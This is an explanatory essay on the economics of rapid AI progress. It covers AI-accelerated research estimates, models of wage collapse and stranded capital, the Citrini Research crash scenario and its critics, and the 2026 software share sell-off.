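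METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's influence shows more in its redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis. Anthropic has mixed incentives, since rapid progress may attract investors but also brings stricter safety obligations.

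Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. thezvi lists at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 times in METR's report. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't show that progress sped up between the two reports. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

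### Tests outside the companies

Independent tests have generally found smaller effects, though on older models or narrower questions. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers slower. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any survey, but only about the tools of that time. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Self-reports like these can be inaccurate, and most respondents had no access to the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers use.

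METR also tested whether AI could improve an algorithm by itself. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further one percent improvement. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. They found some improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars hardly helped.

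Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks the low apples, or easy improvements, and leaves the high ones to people. If that is right, running the same model for longer adds little, but each better model can find improvements that earlier ones could not. The contest is a hard test because people had already found so many improvements. The cost of human work is also uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

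### An acceleration that most of the economy might not notice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns coding, mathematics and other tasks whose results are easy to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, useful for producing goods and services. The loop needs only narrow capability, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm rose slowly.

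In their model, broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep adding to it. Suppose the total feedback in algorithmic research has a strength of 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but each one percent gain in efficiency lowers the response of broad capability by 0.3 percent, perhaps because there is too little data about the work involved. The corresponding figure for broad capability is then 0.9, which is too low for acceleration, so its growth slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

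Narrow progress may also come in spurts. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that step's compute to zero makes the whole process only twice as efficient. Progress then returns to an ordinary pace until AI can improve the other step.

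In a narrow acceleration, the losses would fall mainly on firms whose products AI can both make and check. A software company could lose most of its value within a year or two while most other firms were little affected. Total output might hardly change, because software is a small part of it. The line between narrow and broad acceleration is less sharp in practice, since many other industries use software and mathematics. The economists also note that AI working only on algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Progress could then quickly spread to other fields, leaving firms that had seemed safe little time to prepare.

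### Why speed adds to the cost

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that faster change is probably more costly to adjust to. Its example is the "China shock", the rapid growth of imports from China that put many factory workers elsewhere out of work. Some economists argue that the speed of that change made it more costly. The comparison with AI is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much a faster AI transition would cost.

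Governments may also fall behind, because courts, regulators and legislatures take years to change their rules, and several generations of AI could appear in that time. A small technical lead could also become a very large one if the leading company uses its models to improve the next ones before rivals catch up. Those rivals could then lose much of their value even if their products were still improving.

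Local opposition to data centres could slow AI progress. It stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. If AI progress still depends on more compute, delays like these give workers and firms more time to adjust, but investors who have already paid for chips and land may lose money on them.

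## Models of who loses and who gains when technology changes fast

Investors lose money when a data centre is cancelled or when newer technology makes a finished one useless. Whether the wider economy also loses depends on what then happens to the equipment, the workers and the profits. Economists have modelled several parts of this process. In most of their models, some people lose even when total output rises, and in some models, most of the population does.

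### Equipment and skills that lose their value early

Suppose a company buys equipment for $100m, expects to use it for ten years, and writes off $10m of the cost each year. If a new technology makes the equipment worthless after nine years, the company loses the $10m it has not yet written off. If the same technology arrives after two years, the loss is $80m, eight times as much.

The $80m is a loss to the owner but not, by itself, to the economy, because the price of the equipment is a sunk cost. Whether the economy gains from switching depends on the cost of making the product from now on. Suppose the old equipment costs $6m a year to run. If new equipment can do the same work for $5m a year, including the cost of building it, switching saves $1m a year, however much of the old cost is still on the books. If the new equipment would cost $8m a year, switching would waste $2m a year, but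 customers probably wouldn't switch, because the owner of the old equipment could undercut the newcomer.

Getty and Tkachenko (2026), in *Capital growth since the 19th century*, disagree. They class any unexpected loss of capital value as a deadweight, or real, loss, but expect markets to avoid most such losses. A company that has recovered $90m from its old equipment can pay for a replacement more easily than one that has recovered $20m, so sellers have a reason to introduce new technology only as fast as the old wears out.

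The owner's money is gone, but customers may gain more than she lost, as they did in the software firm example. The argument about sellers works best for a single seller whose customers own the old equipment. An AI company with several rivals would lose sales by waiting, and it often sells to the customers of the firms it makes obsolete, not to those firms. The paper's data cover national saving and the growth of capital, so they don't test how quickly sellers introduce new products.

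Idle workers and equipment are a real loss, and so are some lost skills. If AI does a bookkeeper's work for less, her training loses value just as the old equipment did, and she earns less, but her clients pay less. If she is also good at managing an office and three years without work leave her out of practice, nobody gains from the loss of that skill. Many people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs earn less for years afterwards, probably partly because their skills fade while they are out of work.

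Bankruptcy destroys value when it breaks up a firm that is worth more as a whole. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $15m a year in interest, which it could pay when it earned $20m before interest, but AI has reduced those earnings to $12m. At ten times its earnings, the business is still worth $120m. If the lenders agree to accept less, they lose money but the firm keeps producing. If they can't agree and sell the equipment in pieces for $50m, about $70m of value disappears. This is more likely after a sudden change, because the companies that would normally buy the whole business may be in trouble at the same time.

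Firms can also waste investment by misjudging how fast technology will change. If the buyers of the $100m equipment had known that it would be useful for only two years, they would have bought something cheaper or built something else. The new technology may still make the economy better off than it would be without it, but some of the investment in the equipment was wasted because the buyers didn't see the change coming. Firms can make the opposite mistake if they expect AI to take over accounting within two years and it takes twenty. They may stop training accountants and pay for data centres that stand half empty.

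### Profits taken from rivals

A company that develops a better product doesn't bear the losses of the company it replaces. This matters a great deal in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992), which turned Schumpeter's idea into a mathematical model. Each innovator in the model has a monopoly on the best version of a product until someone invents a better one and takes over the monopolist's profit. Economists call this business stealing.

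Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns $50m a year from a program. A rival could spend an extra $20m a year to develop a slightly better version, which customers value at $5m a year more. If the rival takes over the whole market and charges for the improvement, it earns $55m a year, or $35m after development costs. But the economy as a whole is $15m a year worse off, because it spends $20m on an improvement worth $5m. The other $50m of the rival's revenue is a transfer from the first firm's shareholders to the rival's.

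This example assumes that the old firm leaves the market without cutting its price. If it did cut its price, the rival could charge only for the improvement, so it would expect to earn $5m and wouldn't spend $20m to get it. Business stealing is therefore most wasteful where a small technical lead wins nearly all the customers at the old price.

Aghion and Howitt's model also includes effects that can lead to too little innovation. An innovator earns profits only until the next invention, but later inventors can build on her idea forever. Customers also keep part of the benefit while she has her monopoly. Suppose a new program would be worth $30m a year to society for twenty years, or $600m in total, but its developer could collect only $20m a year for three years, or $60m, before rivals caught up. If the program cost $100m to develop, nobody would develop it, and society would miss out on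 a net gain of $500m. Private incentives can therefore produce too much innovation or too little, and the model doesn't show which is more likely in general.

Faster AI could encourage business stealing by making small improvements cheaper to develop, but it could also discourage investment in innovation by shortening how long any firm stays ahead. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that firms will not keep investing in ever-faster innovation if each innovator's profits disappear almost immediately. They cite a model in which an innovation needs two stages of work and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that rewards investment in the other stage, so growth is slower than it was without AI.

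### Gains that investors cannot buy

Owning shares in every company only partly protects an investor if AI moves profits from old firms to new ones. Gains on the new firms she owns can offset her losses on the old ones. But as Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas (2012) explain in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*, the firms that will take the profits may not exist yet, so nobody can buy their shares.

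Suppose the companies on the stock market earn a combined $100bn a year. New technology raises total profits to $120bn, but firms not yet founded will earn 30 percent of the new total, which leaves the existing companies with $84bn. For an investor who owns a slice of the whole market, her portion of the profits shrinks by 16 percent even though total profits rise by 20 percent. She can buy shares in the new firms once they are for sale, but by then the price reflects their success, and most of the gain has gone to founders and early backers.

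*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to a sudden leap in AI, using "singularity" to mean a large but finite jump in AI productivity. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, divides the population into ordinary households and the owners of private AI companies. In his main example, output rises by 50 percent and the households' share of it halves.

Suppose households start with $70 of every $100 that people consume, and the AI owners with $30. After the jump, the total is $150, and households get 35 percent of it, or $52.50. Their consumption has fallen by 25 percent, while the AI owners' consumption has more than tripled, to $97.50. With output up by half, households could have lost a third of their share and been no worse off. Because their share halved, output would have had to double for them to break even.

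The model assumes, without an explanation, that households' share halves. It is useful for showing how most people can lose even when output rises greatly, and what could be done about it. In a more extreme example, output rises tenfold and households' share falls by 95 percent, so their consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would then raise households' consumption to 3.5 times its starting level, even if the government wasted 27 percent of the revenue. After the smaller jump in output, the same tax would leave households only slightly better off than at the start.

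Households in the model can still buy shares in publicly traded AI companies. These shares pay out most when households have lost their other income to AI, so they partly insure against that loss, and investors pay more for them. If the chance of a jump is 1 percent a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. A high price for AI shares could therefore partly reflect fear of AI.

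AI agents wrote most of the paper, including the model and the proofs, from an outline of a page and a half. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen reports that one proposition is incorrect as written. According to that proposition, households that can't insure themselves may want to block AI development even when the economy as a whole would benefit, but this holds only if the model leaves out the risk of human extinction. The 25 percent loss doesn't depend on the proposition, because it follows from multiplying 1.5 by 0.5 to get 0.75.

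### When wages rise, stall or collapse

Most people live mainly on wages, so the largest possible losses are in wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. In this model people can do every task, so their wages depend on whether there is enough work that only people can do to employ everyone.

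Whether automation lowers wages depends on how many machines there are as well as on what they can do. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, output requires equal amounts of every task, and a machine does as much work as a person at any task it can do. If machines can do 75 percent of the tasks, there are just enough machines for those tasks and just enough workers for the rest. If machines can do 90 percent, there are too few machines for their tasks and too many workers for the other 10 percent. Some workers have to go back to tasks that machines can do, where no employer will pay them more than it costs to use a machine. Competition then pulls all wages down to that level. With more than 900 machines, workers would be scarce again and wages would recover.

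The paper starts with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. The table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens if machines become able to do more tasks but nobody builds more machines. Output and wages both start at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 75% | 127 | 65 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

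Output rises by almost a third, wages fall by almost two-thirds, and the income of the machines' owners roughly triples.

In reality, higher returns would encourage people to build more machines, and that raises wages, because plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, their formulas and example values give these long-run results:

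| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation makes workers better off as long as its rate stays at or below 9 percent a year. Beyond that, people can't build equipment fast enough to keep up, and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though machines never take over every task. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also stresses that automation can reduce wages just by being too quick. The thresholds depend on how much people save and how productive machines are, so they are illustrations of the mechanism rather than predictions of when it would set in.

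If, instead, there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually take over all of them, and wages collapse however much people save. In the paper's simulations, when full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year while wages stand still.

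Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation followed by much slower automation, perhaps because law or custom keeps some of the remaining tasks for people. Wages collapse at first but start to recover in about the ninth year, once people have built enough equipment. The loss would be temporary for workers as a group, but someone who was 60 at the start might never see the recovery. Governments could slow automation to prevent such a collapse. When full automation is on its way, slowing it can help workers a great deal, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output.

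How far wages would fall is much less certain than these figures suggest. Trammell and Korinek show that formulas that fit past data equally well can give very different wages after full automation. In the models they review, the result depends most on whether new technology mainly makes people or machines more productive. It also depends on natural resources and on how closely machines can replace people. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise quickly, because even small differences make people more valuable as machines become plentiful. They compare this to immigration by people with different skills, which in such models raises the total pay of the existing population, although some workers lose. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stall unless technology also makes people more productive.

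The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs land or anything else in fixed supply. If machines can then replace people perfectly, wages fall towards zero, because ever more machines compete with people for the same land. Wages can also fall if investors move money from equipment that helps workers into robots that replace them. For example, a builder produces less if his employer sells the crane to buy robots, even if no robot has taken his job.

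In nearly all these cases, workers' share of total income falls towards zero. That doesn't necessarily make them poor. If output rises a hundredfold and workers' share falls from 60 to 3 percent, they earn five times as much as before.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, argues that total wages must end up higher with AGI than without it. Some workers could always move to a place without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the rest of the economy has to pay people at least that much. Restrepo notes that this fails if AGI uses up a limited resource that people also need. The argument also doesn't show how total wages would be divided among workers.

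A further limit is that Restrepo's model has no equipment except computing power, and its economy before AGI lacks even that. He therefore compares wages after AGI with what people could produce by hand. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model never fall below that level either, but they do collapse all the way to it. Today's wages are higher because people work with a lot of equipment. Anyone who left for a place without AGI would need to take that equipment along, and its owners might earn more by using it elsewhere.

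In a preliminary part of the paper, Restrepo also compares gradual and abrupt transitions. If AI methods exist for many tasks but chips are scarce, the economy automates the tasks one by one as it builds more chips, and total wages don't fall. If chips are plentiful and only the methods are missing, each new method can immediately replace everyone who does the task it automates, and total wages may suddenly drop. Such a hardware overhang would therefore make sudden losses more likely. Meanwhile, people whose tasks come last would earn very high wages until those tasks were automated too.

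Like the growth models, these wage models leave out idle workers. They also leave out a collapse in spending, because they assume that everything the economy produces is sold.

### Why owners of AI can lose too

If wages fall while output rises, the obvious protection is to own AI. But AI systems become obsolete as well, sometimes within months. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, treat an AI model as an asset whose value depends on how it compares with its rivals. When prices are equal, a company's share of the market is

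share = K^θ / (sum of K^θ for all companies)

Here K is the capability of a company's model, and θ (theta) describes how strongly customers prefer more capable models. Suppose two companies have equally good models and half of the market each. If one of them doubles its model's capability, the other company's share falls to a third of the market if θ is 1, and to a ninth if θ is 3, even though that company's model works as well as it did before.

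Even the leading company loses value if it stops investing, because the others keep improving. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. With four companies and θ at 2, their formula implies that an idle leader's model loses about 2.5 percent of its value for every 1 percent advance in the best available technology. The paper is a preprint, and its proof that a rival's progress devalues a company's model covers only companies with less than half of the market. The mechanism is still plausible wherever customers can easily switch.

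The loss can be large if a better model appears early. Suppose a company spends $1bn on training a model and then earns $50m a month from it after running costs, so that it needs 20 months to recover its money. If a rival takes its customers after eight months, the company fails to recover $600m. Much of that may be a transfer, since customers now have a better model, but some may be waste from business stealing, in which companies spend heavily to overtake each other by small amounts. Firms that build products on other companies' models face an additional risk, because the next general model may do what their product does.

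Chips hold their value better than models in one respect, since a company can use them to train and run the next model. But Korinek and Suh point out that computing power may earn very high returns only until companies have built enough of it, and then earn no more than other equipment. An investor who correctly predicts a take-off could therefore still lose money by choosing the wrong AI company or buying chips too late.

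## The argument that fast AI would shrink total spending

The wage models leave out a shortage of buyers, which could reduce an economy's output even as AI raised its capacity. The best-known version of this fear is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a piece of financial fiction that the analysis firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the memo that tells the story, is set in June 2028 and looks back on a crash. Shares in several companies it named fell within days of publication. Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction", so the mechanism matters more than the dates.

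### From cheap software to a crash

The scenario begins when coding agents become good enough for a company to copy much of its business software in weeks. Software companies have to cut their prices. Many of them charge per user, so they also lose sales when their customers cut staff. A customer that dismisses 15 percent of its workforce cancels 15 percent of its licences. The software companies respond by replacing their own staff with AI.

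In 2027 AI agents also start shopping for consumers. They compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent, which ruins businesses that made money from their customers' lack of time or patience. More office workers lose their jobs, and many take worse ones, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.

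Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so when well-paid people lose their jobs, shops and services lose a lot of sales. Those businesses then use more AI to cut costs, and the cycle repeats, "with no natural brake".

In the scenario, the damage spreads through debt as software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and hold over $2.5 trillion. Life insurers had supplied some of that money, and markets crash in November 2027 as the losses reach the insurers. By June 2028, people with excellent credit records are struggling to pay their mortgages, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year. Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38 percent below its peak. Politicians are still arguing about how to help.

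The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026) that AI could destroy many jobs and business models without causing a recession. He also notes that the Citrini memo contains no explicit economic model, so readers have to guess why the economy crashes.

### How quickly companies could replace people

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, doubts that companies will replace office workers so quickly. New technologies have usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as those who have yet to adopt them have less to gain. Even if AI rapidly improved itself, a bank would need just as long to reorganise a department or get a regulator's approval. Surveys in early 2026 showed no sudden rise in daily AI use at work.

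The firm also argues that if many companies replace staff at once, they will bid up the price of compute until some tasks are cheaper to leave to people. This effect protects workers less when AI is much cheaper than they are. If AI does $100 worth of work for $70, its cost has to rise 43 percent before the worker is competitive again, but if AI does the work for $10, its cost has to rise tenfold.

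In a follow-up, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) argues that long tasks are especially expensive because a model keeps reprocessing a growing record of its own work. He claims that compute rises with the square of a task's complexity, so a task ten times as complex would cost a hundred times as much. His main example is Uber, whose technology chief said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget. If that budget was meant for the whole year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. One company's overspending is weak evidence of a general limit, and it suggests that Uber found the AI worth using. If the compute needed for a given task fell threefold each year, the decline would offset even a hundredfold increase in cost in just over four years.

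These are good reasons to expect more than two years between better agents and mass layoffs, but they don't show what would happen to spending if the layoffs came anyway.

The memo also links layoffs to spending more strongly than its figures support. It attributes about 75 percent of discretionary spending to white-collar workers and says that a 2 percent fall in their employment cuts total discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if the 2 percent who lost their jobs had been average spenders in that group and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. A larger fall requires the layoffs to hit unusually big spenders, or workers who still have jobs to start saving out of fear, and the memo describes both. Fear could matter a great deal in a sudden take-off, because millions of people might cut back before AI had replaced them.

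### Where the savings go

Most of the software companies' losses in the memo are transfers to their customers, as in the example of the firm whose shares lost $1.2bn. The same is true of the other businesses that lose out in the memo. In its account of food delivery, new apps pass 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee to the drivers, so the old apps' profits become drivers' pay or lower prices. Shops and their customers keep the money they no longer pay in card fees.

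The economist Paul Krugman makes this point about the economy as a whole in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. People who lose from AI do cut their spending, he argues, but lower prices raise everyone else's real income, so they spend more. He can't think of a case in which technology wiped out an industry and caused a general crisis. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years, for example, without causing a recession. History is only partly reassuring, though, because no earlier technology threatened so many well-paid jobs at once.

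In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro imagines a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs and gain as consumers. He says most workers would do the same even with unemployment at 10.2 percent. The memo assumes that dismissed office workers push down wages elsewhere, which would reduce the gain for some of these people. But employers who pay lower wages keep the difference or pass it on.

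Citrini Research uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It says machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. But the machines' owners buy them, and so do the people who build data centres and supply electricity. Citadel Securities adds that national accounts have to balance. Every sale is also a purchase, and statisticians count unsold goods as investment by the firm that holds them. Measured output therefore can't keep booming while total spending collapses.

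That rules out Ghost GDP in its literal form, but not a recession. Output and spending also balance in a depression, when both are low. In the memo, real output falls by mid-2027, which is consistent with the accounting. Whether this could happen depends on what people do with the money AI saves.

### Following $100 of wages

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 a day, all of which she spends, and then replaces her with AI that costs $10 a day. The firm produces as much as before. The $10 pays for electricity, chips and the AI company's staff. Suppose the people who receive it also spend it all. The firm has $90 a day left.

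Total spending stays the same whether the firm pays the $90 to shareholders who spend it, cuts prices for customers who spend what they save, or builds a warehouse. If the shareholders save the money, a bank may lend it to someone who spends it, and if they buy shares with it, the seller has $90 to spend. The clerk has lost her income, but the demand for other people's work has not fallen. Once she finds a job in which she produces as much as before, the economy is $90 a day better off.

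Spending falls if the $90 ends up with people who hold on to it while nobody wants to borrow it. Shops then lose the $100 the clerk used to spend and gain only the $10 the AI suppliers spend. Their staff and owners have $90 less income and cut back too. If each lost dollar of income makes people spend 50 cents less, the first $90 leads to further cuts of $45, $22.50 and so on, for a total fall of $180.

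| What happens to the $90 each day | First change in spending | Change after all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People spend or invest all of it | $0 | $0 |
| Half stays idle | −$45 | −$90 |
| All of it stays idle | −$90 | −$180 |
| All of it stays idle, but the government borrows $60 and gives it to the clerk | −$30 | −$60 |

The company described in the memo falls between these cases. It used to spend $100m a year on staff and $5m on AI, and now it spends $70m on staff and $20m on AI. Half of the $30m it saves on staff goes to AI, and the other half is left as profit. Elsewhere the memo says every dollar saved on staff went into AI. If that were true, spending would at first only move from shops to chip makers and builders. The crash requires much of the remaining profit to stay idle during an enormous investment boom, and the memo doesn't explain why it would.

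Some of the money could also leave the country. In the memo, Taiwan and South Korea prosper from selling chips and other AI equipment, while India loses much of its income from exporting computer services, which had been more than $200bn a year. India's output could fall sharply even if the world's output rose.

### Why companies might not stop in time

Sensible managers might keep laying off workers even if the layoffs destroyed their companies' sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why. In its model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all the companies in the industry.

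In the paper's example, AI does work for $30 that a worker was paid $100 to do, so the company saves $70. The dismissed worker replaces 30 percent of her lost pay through a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If the industry consists of ten equal companies, the one that dismissed her bears only $3.50 of that loss.

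It also costs money to fit AI into a company's work, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Competing companies keep automating even after the extra savings no longer cover the added costs and lost sales across the industry. When there are very many companies, they automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profit. According to the model's formulas, they then earn no more than if none of them had automated. A manager who foresees this still automates, because holding back would mainly protect her rivals' sales.

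This is the best defence of the memo's claim that companies could make reasonable choices with a bad collective result. But it doesn't show that output would fall. In the basic version, every company always produces and sells the same amount, and weaker spending only lowers the price, so buyers gain some of what the companies lose. The model also covers a single industry and assumes that owners spend none of their profits there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this and other assumptions and still find some excess automation. But spending that one industry loses may go to another.

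Xupeng Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University, models the spiral for the whole economy in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which he calls a stress test and not a forecast. In his model, AI replaces workers but also creates new tasks for people. Workers' share of income holds steady, falls to a new level or collapses to zero, depending on which happens faster. But the proof in the main text doesn't support his threshold for a collapse, because its stability formula implies that faster replacement would make workers' share more stable, the opposite of what he concludes.

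His equation for consumer spending still helps estimate the size of the problem. Suppose workers spend 80 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. In the Citrini memo, workers' share of US output falls from 56 to 46 percent in four years. That would move 10 cents of every dollar of income from workers to owners and lower consumer spending by 6 percent of output. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2 percent of US output in early 2026, so it would have to quadruple to fill the gap alone. Other investment, exports or government spending could fill part of the gap.

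### Why debts and slow prices matter

Even a lasting drop in spending doesn't have to reduce output. If people spend 5 percent less and all prices and wages also fall by 5 percent, they can buy the same goods as before. But employers rarely cut pay quickly, and many prices stay fixed for months, so when spending falls, companies sell less and lay off workers.

Faster price cuts would not solve everything, because payments on mortgages and other loans generally don't shrink when prices fall. Suppose a household earns $100,000 a year after tax and pays $30,000 of it on its mortgage. If prices and wages fall by 10 percent, it earns $90,000 but still pays $30,000. The remaining $60,000 buys about 5 percent less than the $70,000 it had left before. The lender's $30,000 buys more, so this is partly a transfer, but lenders may spend less of an extra dollar than borrowers do.

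Krugman thinks debt is the only way AI could cause a recession. If the people and companies that lose from AI are heavily in debt, they may have to cut spending much more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence that the losers are heavily in debt. Smith also considers a financial crisis caused by failing business models "vaguely plausible", but not very likely.

The memo's numbers suggest that the direct losses on software loans would be manageable. In its scenario, some of the largest private lenders report that software makes up 7 to 13 percent of their assets, and a $5bn loan to the software company Zendesk falls to 58 cents on the dollar. If 13 percent of the $2.5 trillion in private credit were software loans and all of them fell that far, lenders would lose about $137bn, or 0.4 percent of a year's US output. These losses would cause a general crisis only if they spread,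 for example because insurers had to sell other assets at the same time, or because nobody knew which insurer held the bad loans. The memo describes both, and small initial losses can grow into crises, but it assumes that regulators don't stop the spread.

The mortgage link is weaker at the stage the memo reaches. The memo's typical borrower made a 20 percent down payment. If she borrowed $800,000 to buy a $1m house and its price falls by 11 percent, she can sell it for $890,000 and repay the loan. She loses most of her down payment, but the bank loses nothing. Banks would start to lose money if prices fell by more than about 20 percent, or somewhat less after selling costs. Many forced sales in the same city could push prices down that far, especially if the likely buyers had also lost income.

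### When output would really fall

Citadel Securities argues that a lasting fall in demand requires much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, almost no new investment, no response from the government and unlimited growth in compute. That may be right for a permanent slump, but a severe recession of two or three years needs much less. It could happen if owners of AI neither spent nor invested a large part of their gains, if many of those who lost out had debts fixed in money terms, and if prices, wages and economic policy all adjusted slowly.

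For total output to shrink, job losses would also have to reduce it by more than AI raised it. Unemployment was about 4.3 percent when Citadel Securities replied to the memo. If it rose to the memo's figure of 10.2 percent with the same number of people wanting work, about 6 percent fewer people would have jobs. Output would still be higher if each remaining worker produced over 7 percent more, which would take productivity growth of about 3 percent a year until June 2028. In the memo's scenario, productivity grows at its fastest rate since the 1950s, so output could still rise despite the job losses.

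Policy could close much of the gap in spending. A central bank can cut interest rates so that more people borrow the idle savings. If rates are already close to zero, or companies are too frightened to borrow at any rate, the government can borrow the money and give it to households. If people spent 80 cents of each dollar, filling a gap of 6 percent of output would take payments of 7.5 percent. By the memo's own account, the US ran deficits of 15 percent of output during the pandemic. The new payments would probably cause less inflation than the pandemic payments did, because the economy would have unused workers and equipment.

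Citrini Research is right that lower interest rates can't make human intelligence scarce again, but they don't have to restore the old jobs to prevent a fall in total spending. Citrini's point about timing is more convincing. Well-paid people who lose their jobs can live on savings for two or three quarters, so official figures show the problem late. Tax receipts from wages fall just as more people need help, and politicians may spend months arguing over who should pay.

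If a take-off lasted ten years, a one-year delay would do limited damage. In a two-year take-off, the same delay would last for half of the transition, and companies that only needed customers for another year might close in the meantime.

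## What share prices and interest rates show

In the Citrini memo, US share prices collapse while politicians are still arguing about how to help. Investors trade on what they expect to happen, so actual share prices could give an early sign of a sudden take-off, well before official figures on jobs and output. The prices' usefulness as a guide to the economy would depend on whose gains and losses they include.

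A company's share price can fall because investors expect lower profits, expect profits to end sooner, or want a higher return for waiting and taking risks. The price leaves out what customers gain from cheaper products. A stock index, which combines the prices of listed companies, also leaves out private companies and ones that don't exist yet.

Very different expectations can produce the same fall in share prices. Shares in a company valued at 15 times a steady profit lose 26 percent if investors come to expect 26 percent less profit from now on. They lose just as much if investors expect the profit to continue unchanged for 21 years and then stop, or if they see a 36 percent chance that it will stop after five years. In the last two cases, a few years of good results would hardly show whether the investors were right.

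### The software sell-off of 2026

Software shares lost about that much in early 2026. The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 percent between late January and its low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own programs cheaply, like the customers in the example of the software firm. The fall sped up after Anthropic released tools for legal, sales and marketing work. It became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's name for programs that customers rent.

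The index began to recover in late June, and by 6 October it was at its highest since November 2025. Profits had not collapsed. At the end of March, in the middle of the sell-off, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8 percent in 2026. By October they expected 20.6 percent, which raised the expected profit for the year by about 6 percent.

By late November the software index was slightly below where it had started the year, but individual companies had done very differently. The Taiwanese news site udn's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌* (2026) gives these changes for the year to that point:

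| Company | Main business | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | Up 89% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Up 72% |
| Salesforce | Software for managing customers | Down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design software | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | Down 58% |

Intuit's shares would have to rise by 138 percent to return to their starting price, so the sector's recovery did little for anyone who owned only Intuit. The cybersecurity firms gained partly because AI helps hackers. Their shareholders are richer, but if customers are paying more just to stay as safe as before, the extra spending is a cost to the economy. A rising share price can therefore reflect a real loss to the economy, and share prices can also fall because customers are better off.

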